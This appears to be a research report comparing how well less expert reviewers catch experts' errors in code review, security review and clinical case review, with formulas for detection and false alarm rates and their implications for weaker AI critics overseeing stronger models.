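# Do less expert reviewers catch experts' errors? Evidence from code review, medicine and peer review, and what it implies for weaker AI critics

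## How error catching by reviewers is measured

Organisations that depend on expert work usually have someone else check it before it takes effect. In code review, programmers read each other's changes before adding them to the product. Pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions, and journal editors send manuscripts to referees. The checker often knows less than the author, either because the people who know most are few and busy or because nobody else knows as much. The same is true when AI developers have a weaker model criticise or judge a stronger model's work.

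Error-catching rates from studies in software engineering, medicine and scientific publishing are hard to compare. "Reviewers caught half the errors" might mean half of the errors the researchers planted, or half of those that somebody eventually found. The rate also doesn't show whether anyone changed the work as a result, or how many sound decisions the reviewers objected to.

### Who counts as less expert

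A less expert reviewer has less training, experience or specialist knowledge in the work being checked than its author. The clearest case is a junior in the same field, such as a doctor in specialist training (a trainee, or resident) who checks a plan made by a fully qualified specialist (a senior doctor, called an attending or consultant). The trainee has the same kind of knowledge as the senior doctor, but less of it. A nurse who checks a doctor's order belongs to another profession and may know more than the doctor about part of the work, such as how fast a drug can safely run through a drip. A statistician who referees a cell biology paper may be as eminent as its author but unable to tell whether a photograph shows the right cells.

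A junior will probably miss most of what the senior misses, along with other errors. An outsider may miss a lot that any insider would see, yet catch something that insiders have stopped noticing. Expertise also has to be judged error by error. If a pharmacist spots that two drugs a doctor prescribed interact badly, the doctor is more senior, but the pharmacist was probably the expert on that interaction. In their data on a telephone banking system, Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, distinguished evaluators with no special training, usability specialists, and "double specialists" who also knew that kind of interface.

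Studies mostly measure expertise by years of experience or job title, which are easy to collect but can mislead. Baltes and Diehl (2018) surveyed 335 developers in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* and concluded that more experienced developers are not necessarily more expert. In the experiment in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, two groups of doctors had both practised for a little over three years, but the group that knew less about how to distinguish the diseases made more diagnostic errors.

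The knowledge a reviewer needs can be even narrower, such as familiarity with a particular file, patient or dataset. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out that many developers review modules they never wrote. A developer with fifteen years of experience may therefore know less about the code under review than a junior developer who patched it last month. It is not clear which kind of knowledge matters more. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) cites work at Microsoft in which earlier experience with a file made reviews more useful. It also cites ratings of review comments in which general coding experience mattered most and familiarity with the file had no significant association with usefulness. The most careful studies measure different kinds of experience separately. For instance, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021)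 counts the changes a reviewer has written separately from the reviews they have done.

### From noticing an error to repairing it

A review removes an error only if the reviewer notices it and says so. The author, or whoever is in charge, then has to heed the objection, and the resulting change has to fix the error. Speaking up means telling a more senior person that their decision looks wrong, and uptake is whether the work changes because of the objection.

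The success rates at these four steps multiply. In an invented example, nurses on a ward notice 60% of the wrong orders, mention 70% of those they notice, and persuade the doctor in 80% of the cases they mention, and the doctor's new order is right 90% of the time. Checking then removes about 30% of the wrong orders, even though each step succeeds at least 60% of the time. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer reports. It includes both noticing and mentioning, so on this ward it is 42%. A researcher who hands nurses a chart and asks for everything wrong with it will get a rate closer to 60%, because speaking up in a test carries no risk.

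Other writers on error divide the sequence into similar steps. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* lists detecting, reporting and correcting. Najafi Ghezeljeh, Ashghali Farahani and Kafami Ladani (2023), in *Attempting to protect self and patient*, interviewed intensive care staff and found an additional step in the middle, deciding who should make the correction. Few studies measure each step. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) does so for an AI system that drafts insurance decisions and a second component that criticises them. The critic caught 87% of genuine issues, 78% of its flags led to a revision, and 91% of corrections succeeded. These figures can't be multiplied to give the share of genuine issues that were corrected, because the 78% covers all flags, including mistaken ones.

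Reviewers can also object to correct decisions. If the author gives way, the result is an introduced error, a term that also covers mistakes created by the review process itself, such as a wrong idea that a team picks up during a long discussion and that no member held beforehand. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that a reviewer reports as wrong. Papers often report a different measure under a similar name. The insurance study gives a "false positive rate" of 12% and explains it as about one flag in eight, which is a share of the flags, not of the correct items. The two rates can differ widely. A hypothetical reviewer sees 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and objects to 25 of the wrong ones and 19 of the correct ones. The false alarm rate is 2% (19 of 950), but 43% of the objections are mistaken (19 of 44).

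### Procedural and integrative errors

A procedural error is a departure from a known rule, routine or format that is visible in one place, so a careful reviewer needs only to know the rule to catch it. An integrative error is visible only to someone who combines several pieces of information or knows the wider context. The examples below are invented.

| | Procedural | Integrative |
|---|---|---|
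| Code | A function opens a file and never closes it, against the team's written rules. | A function now returns prices in cents. It runs correctly, but an invoicing module elsewhere still expects euros. |
| Medicine | An order gives ten times the maximum dose printed on the drug's label. | An order gives the usual dose, but last night's blood test shows that the kidneys, which clear the drug, are failing. |
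| Research paper | Percentages that should total 100 add up to 112. | The paper describes random assignment, but dates in the methods and an appendix imply that every control patient came before the first treated one. |

Patel, Shine and Almoosa (2014), in *Error Recovery in the Wilderness of ICU*, make much the same distinction for intensive care doctors, between procedural errors and those that require integrating several elements of a case. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) has a category of "surface errors" in mathematical text, which a reader can catch within a single equation. But which kind an error is depends on the reader. Whoever wrote the invoicing module will see the cents problem at once, while a nurse looking at an electronic drug chart may have to work out what the doctor meant from what the system recorded, a difficulty staff describe in *Strategies used to detect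 and mitigate system-related errors over time*. An omission such as a missing allergy entry is procedural if the form has a box for it, but integrative if the reader has to think of asking.

Less expert reviewers presumably catch procedural errors fairly well and integrative errors poorly. If so, a single detection rate for "errors" depends heavily on the mix of error types the researchers used.

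### Three ways of studying review

Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know how many errors there were, and the direct way to ensure that is to plant them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and counted how many various AI systems reported. Planting errors also lets everyone review the same material. But the researcher decides how hard the errors are to catch. Litvak discarded a first batch as too easy and got harder ones partly by deleting sentences. If reviewers catch 40% of errors in one experiment and 60% in another, the whole difference may therefore come from which errors were planted, so it is much safer to compare groups within one experiment than across experiments.

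Planting errors also doesn't give a false alarm rate by itself, because the original papers had flaws of their own. When a reviewer reports something that nobody planted, it may be a false alarm or a real discovery, and Litvak did not try to tell which. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) partially addresses this by also giving the reviewer a copy of each paper with no planted errors. The other copies have only four planted errors each, to keep the density closer to that of a real paper. In both studies, it remains unclear whether planted errors resemble natural ones. Planted-error tests also usually have no author who could respond to the review, so they don't measure whether authors act on what reviewers report.

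Studies of real work capture natural errors, real stakes and whether authors changed anything after review. Researchers can read the comments on past code changes or sit in on ward rounds, as Patel and colleagues did, but they cannot count errors that nobody ever noticed. They can partly address this by starting from defects that surfaced later and looking back at the reviews that missed them, as in the study of missed security defects, though such defects are unlikely to be a fair sample of all defects. The way reviews are assigned can also bias comparisons between reviewers. If a team sends its riskiest changes to its most senior people, those changes may show more bugs afterwards, which could be misread as evidence that experience makes reviewers worse.

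In the remaining design, editors or senior colleagues read the reviews and grade them. This is easy to do and captures qualities such as clarity and usefulness that a count of errors leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the review was right. Graders may also reward length for its own sake, and *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomised trial on whether evaluators prefer needlessly padded reviews. A more serious problem for this report's question is that when a junior reviewer catches something senior people tend to overlook, a senior grader is likely to overlook it too and mark the best comment in the review as a mistake.

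Few studies of any design test whether less expert reviewers catch experts' real errors, so it helps to check whether reviewer expertise varied, whether the author was more expert than the reviewer, and whether the errors were real. If a study included only trainees and they found 40% of the errors, we can't attribute the misses to inexperience, because senior doctors might have found 40% as well. Often the researchers wrote the faulty code or chart themselves, so there is no real author whose expertise can be compared with the reviewer's, and the invented errors may be ones that an expert would seldom make.

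Measuring how well reviewers catch errors requires knowing the true errors, and even a reference standard that looks objective can get these wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) labelled 90 code changes right or wrong by running strict tests, then had AI models review them. When they rechecked the labels by hand and with AI help, they changed eleven, mostly because a test required a detail that wasn't part of the task. Under the original labels, a reviewer that correctly accepted code with this kind of mislabelling would have appeared to miss an error.

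### When checking makes the work worse

Suppose that a share p of an expert's decisions is wrong, that the reviewer's detection rate is d and the false alarm rate f, and that the expert follows every objection. A right objection leads to a correct repair, and a wrong one turns a sound decision into a bad one. After the review the share of wrong decisions is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

where the first term stands for the errors that the reviewer missed and the second for those that the reviewer introduced. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derive an equivalent formula for language models that revise their own answers, and *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) uses the same bookkeeping, with one rate for answers that go from wrong to correct and one for the reverse.

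In a hypothetical example, an expert makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong (p = 5%), and a reviewer catches half of those errors (d = 50%), leaving 25. If the reviewer also objects to 2% of the 950 sound decisions, that adds 19 new errors. The total is then 44, or 4.4%, a little better than the expert alone. If the false alarm rate (f) is 3%, it adds 28.5 errors and the error rate rises to 5.35%, which is worse than the expert alone. The review breaks even when f = pd/(1 − p), here about 2.6%, which is the point at which half of the objections are right.

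Guidance on double checks in hospitals tends to leave out the second term. *Double-Checking* (2003), a column for hospital pharmacists, argues that if 5% of dispensed drugs are wrong and checkers miss 5% of errors, only 0.25% will reach patients wrong. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, uses the same calculation to get from 10% to 0.5%. This may be nearly correct for counting tablets, because two people who disagree can count again and immediately reject a wrong objection, but it is a poor model of a dispute about a diagnosis.

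Experts do not follow every objection. Suppose the expert accepts 80% of the right objections and 20% of the wrong ones, with the false alarm rate still at 3%. Of the 25 right objections, 20 now lead to repairs, which leaves 30 errors, and only 5.7 of the 28.5 wrong objections introduce new ones. The error share falls to about 3.6%, even though more than half of the reviewer's objections were wrong. This improvement depends on the expert telling good objections from bad ones. An expert who accepts half of all objections, right and wrong alike, ends up with an error share of about 5.2%, which is still worse than no review. How often experts can tell the difference when the objection concerns their own work is an empirical question.

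False alarms matter more when the expert is better. If d is still 50%, every objection is followed and the expert errs 20% of the time, the reviewer's false alarm rate can reach 12.5% before the review does more harm than good. At an error share of 5% the limit is the 2.6% above, and at 1% it is about 0.5%. The limit falls because a better expert leaves fewer errors to find and more sound decisions to spoil. *MatSciBench* (2025) offers this as the reason why language models that reconsidered their answers to materials science questions lost the most accuracy on the easy ones.

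The base rate of errors also affects how likely a single objection is to be right. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) makes this point about software that flags AI-written text. If a detector catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest work, about 81% of its flags are correct when one text in twenty breaks the rules, but only about 45% are when one in a hundred does.

The formula is crude in some ways. It counts every error as equally bad, though preventing one fatal overdose may justify many needless phone calls. It also treats every wrong objection the expert follows as harmful, when the usual result may be a sound decision in slightly different words. And it leaves out the expert's time.

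### More than one reviewer

If one reviewer misses half the errors, perhaps several will miss fewer. When n reviewers each have detection rate d and their misses are independent, at least one of them will report a given error with probability

1 − (1 − d)^n

so with d = 50%, two reviewers catch 75% of the errors and three catch 87.5%. Nielsen and Landauer fitted this curve to studies of interface testing and noted that it ignores a likely positive correlation between the problems that different people find.

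The correlation arises even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that when one method of finding faults is applied twice, assuming independence always overestimates how many faults are found, unless all faults are equally hard to find. Suppose half the errors are easy, so that each reviewer misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 90%. The average miss rate is 50%, as before. But two reviewers together miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, so they catch 59% instead of the 75% expected under independence. A third reviewer raises this only to about 63%. An error that the first reviewer missed is more likely to be a hard one, so the second will probably miss it too.

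Difficulty is only one source of shared errors, which are errors that two people are both likely to make or miss. ISMP distinguishes one person's mental slips, such as miscalculating a dose, from errors encouraged by the surroundings, such as misreading a badly designed label. A second person seldom repeats the slip but may well misread the same label. The first person can also influence the second. A nurse who holds up a syringe and announces five units of insulin can lead the colleague to expect that amount, so ISMP wants the second person to do the calculation without knowing the first result. For AI reviewers, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separates four ways of being independent of the author: not having seen the conversation that produced the work, not having reviewed the work before, not being subordinate to the author, and being a different model.

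Two reviewers can catch more errors together than the independence formula predicts if the errors that are easy for one are hard for the other. With this change to the example, each reviewer still misses half of the errors, but together they miss only 9% (0.1 × 0.9). Littlewood and colleagues show that beating the formula requires the two reviewers' difficulties to be negatively correlated. This is the best theoretical argument for using a reviewer from another profession or field, who may be weaker overall than the author's colleagues but better at catching the errors they tend to miss.

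False alarms also accumulate as reviewers are added. If three reviewers each independently object to 3% of sound decisions, at least one of them will object to 8.7% of sound decisions. An expert with the original 5% error share who gave way to every objection would end up wrong 8.9% of the time, even if the reviewers' misses were fully independent.

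## Developers of differing experience looking for flaws in code

Most code review now happens in a web tool that shows the old and new lines of a program side by side. One or more colleagues comment on the change, and the author replies or revises until they approve it.

Most of the problems that reviewers find this way make code hard to maintain but don't make it malfunction. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research that puts them at 75% of the defects found in review. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) argued from experience at Microsoft that reviews often miss the functional problems that should block a change, and that effective reviewing takes specific skills. Much of the research on what those skills are concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit.

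### Years of experience

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation, includes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser, and cross-site request forgery makes that browser send commands the user never intended. SQL injection lets an attacker type text into a form that the database runs as a command. No reviewer found all seven vulnerabilities. The reviewers' effectiveness was low overall and varied widely, but it did not correlate with experience or education.

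With only thirty people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably not detect a modest benefit of experience.

The reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, so some of the variation between them probably reflects how readily they flag code rather than how well they tell bad code from good. Keeping only the reviewers who found the most real vulnerabilities would tend to keep those with the most false reports too. The same trade-off arises with AI critics trained to find bugs.

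*Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance?* (Wong and Wilson, 2003) had a larger sample but a much narrower range of experience. It gave 192 information systems students an hour to find defects in a design document. Students with more reviewing experience found slightly more real defects (a correlation of 0.18, or about 3% of the variation). They raised about as many false alarms as the others (a correlation of −0.04), though fewer of their reports were too vague to use. Only a quarter of the students had ever reviewed software, and the average experience was three months, so the study compares beginners with slightly more practised beginners. Training in reviewing made no significant difference, but only 36 students had received any.

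### Knowing a flaw and thinking to look for it

Reviewers can miss a flaw because they don't know about that kind of flaw or because their attention is elsewhere. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tried to separate these causes by giving reviewers a second chance. Their 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. The code didn't check users' input. For 80 participants, chosen at random, this allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack. For the other 66, the program accepted a negative number of vacation days, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying.

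In the first review, 52 of the 80 (65%) found the SQL flaw and 14 of the 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw. The researchers then announced that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative-number flaw did. The remaining 60 people never found the flaw in their version.

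So nearly half of those who missed the SQL flaw knew enough to recognise it but hadn't been looking for it. Most of them said afterwards that they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped much less with the negative-number flaw, but ignorance doesn't explain all of the remaining misses. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which several participants mistook for the vulnerability. Finding it may have stopped them from searching further.

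The negative-number flaw fits poorly with the idea that reviewers easily catch procedural errors. It sits in one short function and breaks the standard rule to check every input, and most of the people who found it said they had followed that rule. But it has no distinctive pattern to recognise. Reviewers who have seen SQL injection before can spot a database command built from user text on sight, but to find the negative-number flaw they have to imagine someone buying minus five days.

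In practice, reviewers seldom know for certain that a flaw exists. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested a weaker hint. The researchers asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote users' email addresses and password data to an error log when the database failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four sets of instructions, three of which asked them to look for security problems and defined "vulnerability".

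| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction to look for security problems had a very large effect on detection by itself, and neither checklist improved on it significantly, even though the checklists included questions that pointed to the flaws. More than half of the reviewers who had a checklist still missed the log leak. A checklist can direct people to the right place, but they still have to recognise what they see as a problem. Lack of knowledge was the usual explanation for missing MD5 among reviewers who had been told to look for security problems. The comparison doesn't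 cover false alarms, so the instruction may also have made people object to sound code more often.

Years of professional experience had no significant association with finding the flaws in either experiment. People who said they think about vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find the input flaws and the log leak, and people who review code often were more likely to find the input flaws. The estimates for years of experience are imprecise, though. In the model for the log leak, each step up the experience scale (say from 3–5 years to 6–10) is compatible with anything from about a third lower odds of finding the leak to about 40% higher, so a long career could still bring a real advantage. It is safer to conclude that a junior reviewer asked to look for security problems will probably catch more of them than a somewhat more experienced colleague who wasn't asked.

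Most reviewers in practice probably resemble the group that was told nothing about security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) asked 182 practitioners what kinds of issue they focus on in review, and nine mentioned security. When the survey then raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. Some may have given the answer they thought proper, but the SQL experiment suggests another explanation, that people who know about security forget to apply it.

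In these experiments, reviewers of varying experience looked for known errors in code that had no real author. The researchers wrote it from scratch so that no reviewer would have the advantage of already knowing it. This tests general skill fairly, but it removes the knowledge of a particular system that an experienced colleague would normally bring.

### Bugs that Mozilla's reviewers let through

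*Investigating Code Review Quality*, by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, studied 28,127 reviews of changes added in 2013 to the main code of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In 54% of the reviews, the reviewer approved a change that later turned out to have introduced a bug.

The researchers identified these changes by working backwards from bug fixes. A fix usually deletes or rewrites some lines, and the project's history shows which earlier change last touched each of them. The researchers treated that earlier change as a cause of the bug unless it was made after someone reported the bug. Suppose a user reports a crash on 10 April and a developer fixes it in May by rewriting three lines. If two of the lines come from a change made in March and the third from a change made on 20 April, only the March change counts as a cause.

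This method can wrongly flag changes as the source of a bug. Kononenko and colleagues checked the results for 100 randomly chosen commits (recorded changes) by hand and found that 39 of the 429 flagged changes, or 9%, had only altered formatting, comments or blank lines. A bigger problem may be that Mozilla's tracker doesn't separate bug reports from requests for new features, so if a developer rewrote a correct line to add a feature, the method counted the original line as a bug. The method also misses bugs. It ignores added lines, so it can't trace a bug whose fix only inserts a missing check, and it can't trace a bug that nobody has found. Earlier studies put the share of Mozilla changes that introduced bugs at 30% and 42%.

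The study also didn't count the bugs that reviewers caught, so the 54% is not a miss rate. A reviewer who finds nine bugs in a change and overlooks the tenth counts the same as one who approves the same change without reading it.

Kononenko and colleagues measured reviewers' experience by the number of reviews they had completed and their workload by the number of requests in their queue. More experienced reviewers approved fewer changes that introduced bugs, and busier reviewers approved more. Both associations were statistically significant in Mozilla as a whole and in each of its three largest modules, but they were small. If the researchers used natural logarithms, their model implies that a reviewer with ten times as many past reviews was about 3 percentage points less likely to approve a buggy change, and one with a queue ten times as long was about 4 points more likely. The size of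 the change had a much larger effect in the model, where a tenfold increase in lines was associated with an increase of about 23 points. In Firefox for Android, the smallest of the three modules, the differences for experience and workload were each closer to 10 points.

On the overall figures, a reviewer with a tenth of the experience and a tenth of the review queue would do about as well as a busy veteran. Real teams face roughly this choice, because requests pile up on the people who know most. In *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), senior Mozilla developers said that if code authors could not send requests to a whole group, reviews would go to the same few knowledgeable people, overloading them and keeping newcomers from building up knowledge.

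But experienced reviewers may have received the harder changes, which would hide part of their advantage. One result suggests that wide knowledge of the system matters more than the small coefficient for experience implies. Changes to Mozilla's core infrastructure required a "super review" by one of about 30 highly experienced developers. These changes should be riskier, but they were about 14 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than other changes of similar size. This may be because of the super-reviewers' knowledge, but everyone involved may also have been more careful.

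How much attention a change gets may matter at least as much as who reviews it. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) compared components of three open-source projects. They estimated that components whose changes received little discussion had up to five more defects after release, while components where many changes had skipped review had up to two more. In the Mozilla data, too, reviews missed fewer bugs when more developers joined the discussion.

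### Which security flaws reviewers caught in Chromium OS

Mozilla's figures combine all types of bug. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* separates types of flaw in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. It compares 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved code containing one. The researchers collected the two sets in different ways, so these numbers don't give an overall detection rate, but the mix of flaws in each set is informative.

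| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Calculating wrongly, for instance the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Failing to control who has access | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

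The researchers concluded that reviewers tend to catch flaws that show in a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding a larger part of it. The two rows on resources are an example. Both concern the rule that a program must release a resource when it has finished with it and not use it again. Reviewers in this dataset caught 95% of missing releases, which can often be seen within one function. They caught 5% of the cases where another part of the program still used the memory after its release, which a reviewer can notice only by following the memory through the code.

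The way the researchers gathered the flaws probably exaggerates such contrasts. They found the caught flaws by searching review comments for 105 words and word fragments, such as "race", "overflow" and "leak". That search would miss an input flaw that a reviewer caught by asking "can this number be negative?" They took the missed flaws from the project's list of fixed security bugs. A call to a risky function would seldom reach that list if it never caused trouble, so reviewers may have a perfect score on dangerous functions partly because the calls they missed were harmless.

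Still, other evidence supports this. The more directories a change touched, the more likely reviewers were to miss the flaw in it, and this was the strongest predictor in the study. Developers in Braz and Bacchelli's survey said they find it hard to spot interactions between parts of the code that could affect security. Input flaws, which reviewers mostly missed in Chromium OS, were also hard to find in the vacation experiment when no familiar attack was visible.

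Attention seems to matter on live projects as well. Reviewers had about four and a half times the odds of catching a flaw when the change was a bug fix. The researchers think the label makes reviewers more alert, much as the instruction to look for security problems did in the experiment. But bug fixes may also differ from other changes in ways the model doesn't capture.

### Familiarity with the code and general seniority

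In Chromium OS, reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a flaw in it (odds ratio 1.83, where above 1 means detection was more likely). Reviewers who had done more reviews across the whole project were less likely to catch one. The odds ratio was only 0.99 for each additional review, but reviewers' totals ran into the hundreds, and this variable was one of the strongest in the model.

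*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* offers three explanations for this result. People who review a lot may tire of it, have less time for each review, or gain practice that doesn't carry over to security. The first two fit the Mozilla data, where experience helped slightly once the model accounted for the length of each reviewer's queue. The Chromium OS model didn't include workload, so its count of past reviews may partly reflect overwork. The study therefore doesn't show that experience makes people worse at reviewing, but it suggests that a long record of reviews is a poor reason to expect someone to find a particular flaw.

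Having written the code may help reviewers less than having reviewed it before. In Chromium OS, the share of a file's lines that a reviewer had written was not a significant predictor, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

The Microsoft finding mentioned earlier, that familiarity with a file makes reviews more useful, comes from Bosu, Greiler and Bird's *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*. They interviewed developers, trained a classifier on the features those developers valued, such as whether a comment led to a change, and applied it to 1.5 million comments from five projects. According to the RDEL newsletter's summary, *What makes a code review useful?*, 74% of comments from reviewers who had previously worked on a file counted as useful.

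Turzo and Bosu found no such link, though general coding experience was associated with more useful comments. They also found that comments were less useful when the same two people had often reviewed each other's work. In Chromium OS, by contrast, pairs with a longer shared history were slightly more likely to catch a security flaw.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because writing useful comments and detecting flaws are different tasks. A comment suggesting a clearer variable name is useful if the author adopts it, and a developer with wide experience may be able to write many such comments about files they have never seen. Catching a security flaw in a file may depend more on knowing what the rest of the program expects of it. Two developers who know each other's habits may have few stylistic suggestions left to make but still know where the other tends to make mistakes.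 This is a guess, but it would explain why familiarity matters in the Chromium OS data and not in Turzo and Bosu's.

Together, the studies suggest that junior reviewers can probably find flaws that have a recognisable form within a few lines, such as a dangerous function, a missing release or a database command built from user text, if they have learned the form and someone has told them to look. They will probably miss most flaws in access control or in how long a resource remains valid unless they know the surrounding system, as will many senior developers who are new to that part of the code. This is an inference from separate results, because the Chromium OS study doesn't break down its types of flaw by reviewers' experience.

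### Reviewing a senior author's code

Most of these studies provide little evidence about reviewers who know less than the author. Mozilla's reviewers were typically the module's owners or their peers, so they often knew more than the author. A junior developer who reviews a senior developer's code can also miss errors by assuming that the author knows best.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an author's job title affects reviews of their code. In the study, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Labels randomly described each author as either a "Level 1" engineer, the most junior grade, or a "Principal". Reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior's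 work. The effect was modest, about 0.15 on a standardised scale of code quality, and didn't differ significantly between junior and senior reviewers.

Reviewers thought better of code attributed to a senior developer, but they wrote about as many comments on it. This is mildly reassuring, although the researchers counted comments and not bugs found, so reviewers may have made the same number of comments about smaller matters. The reviewers also didn't have to face the author afterwards. An earlier study of more than two million real reviews at Google found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones. Part of that gap is presumably because senior engineers write better code, but Butler and colleagues estimate very roughly that a third of it comes from reviewers judging identical work differently.

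The same experiment varied whether the label said that the author had used AI. This had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. Of the engineers who took part, 98% used AI to write code, and about 81% used it at least occasionally to review code. Junior reviewers today therefore often have an AI assistant, and with its help they may recognise more flaws than the unaided participants in the older experiments did. The assistant's contribution will depend on the same things as before, including whether anyone asks it about security and how much of the surrounding code it has access to.

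### What wrong comments cost

Most obviously, a wrong comment wastes time. Czerwonka and colleagues note that review is often the longest part of getting a change into a product, and a mistaken objection prolongs it because the author has to work out why the reviewer is wrong and then convince them. Even when Microsoft reviewers knew the file, about a quarter of their comments didn't count as useful, though a comment can be useless without being wrong.

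A developer can often settle an objection to their code at once by testing it. If a reviewer says a function crashes on an empty list, the developer can run it on one. It is harder to test an objection that a design will cause trouble later, or that an attacker could get around a check. A developer who is tired of arguing may give in to such an objection and risk introducing an error.

It is hard to tell from the live projects how often this happens. Mozilla's bug tracing links each bug to the approved change as a whole, so a bug the author added at the reviewer's request looks the same in the data as one the author introduced alone and the reviewer missed.

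In the Chromium OS study, the researchers counted a flaw as caught only if they agreed that the code was potentially vulnerable and its author had either acknowledged the problem or made the recommended change. This rule excludes false alarms from the data, but also correct warnings that the author dismissed. If senior authors are more inclined to dismiss warnings from juniors, the study undercounted what junior reviewers noticed.

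## Trainee doctors and radiographers checking the same cases as senior doctors

Most of the code studies measured expertise by years of experience, which is imprecise. Medicine has clearer ranks, because a trainee becomes a senior doctor only after years of supervised practice. Researchers have compared people of different rank at two tasks. One is judging whether colleagues treated a seriously ill patient well, when anything from the first scan to the discharge might be wrong. The other is deciding from breast X-rays whether a woman needs more tests. For the X-rays, they compared radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) with radiographers (imaging staff without a medical degree).

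### Surgeons and surgical trainees reading faulty cases

In *Recovery at the edge of error*, Patel, Cohen and colleagues (2011) planted seven errors in two written cases. Thirteen senior surgeons and 12 trainees (11 of them surgical) read the cases and said aloud what they were thinking. Nobody had told them to expect errors. The first patient probably had diverticulitis, in which pouches in the wall of the colon become inflamed and can burst. The second had two stab wounds in his left side. Patel, Kaufman and Cohen (2014), in *Cognitive Informatics in Health and Biomedicine*, report how many of the 25 doctors found each error.

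| Planted error | What a reader had to realise | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable antibiotic | The colon may leak, and this drug doesn't kill some of the bacteria that live there | 7 |
| Camera examination of the colon | The symptoms suggest diverticulitis, so the camera could burst the colon | 12 |
| No plain X-ray before the CT scan | The X-ray normally comes first because it is quicker | 0 |
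| No stent (a supporting tube) in the ureter before surgery | The ureter, which carries urine from the kidney, runs through the inflamed area | 3 |
| Discharge with an injured ureter | Clear fluid draining after surgery near the ureter is probably urine | 5 |
| No ultrasound of the sac around the heart | The knife may have reached the heart | 5 |
| Pool of blood in the abdomen left unexplored | It lies where the body's largest blood vessels run | 10 |

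The senior doctors found 1.77 of the seven errors on average (25%) and the trainees 1.5 (21%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and years of clinical experience hardly correlated with the number found (r = 0.12). Two surgeons with 21 years of experience each found four errors, the most of anyone. No trainee found more than three. Two senior doctors and one trainee found none.

Twenty-five people are too few to show whether rank makes a difference. The scores are compatible with senior doctors finding over one error more than trainees on average, which would be a large advantage, and also with trainees finding slightly more. It is much more certain that both groups scored low. Several of these errors could have killed the patient, and most readers in both groups missed them.

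According to Patel and colleagues, senior doctors were better at detecting errors that required integrating several elements of a case, while the errors that trainees detected were more procedural. The best evidence for the first claim is the antibiotic, which six senior doctors but only one trainee objected to. Senior doctors also did better on the injured ureter and the unexplored blood, and five more of them suspected that something had gone wrong after the operation without naming the ureter. However, if rank made no difference, a gap at least as wide as the antibiotic's would arise by chance about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and this was the widest gap among seven errors.

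The second claim has less support. Nobody noticed the missing X-ray. Two trainees and one senior doctor, who had at most six years of experience, found the missing stent. The researchers suggest that using stents may be a recent habit, or that experienced surgeons consider them unnecessary. If so, the surgeons who said nothing may not have considered the omission an error. The clearly procedural errors in this experiment were also omissions, and a written story, unlike a form, has no empty box to draw attention to them.

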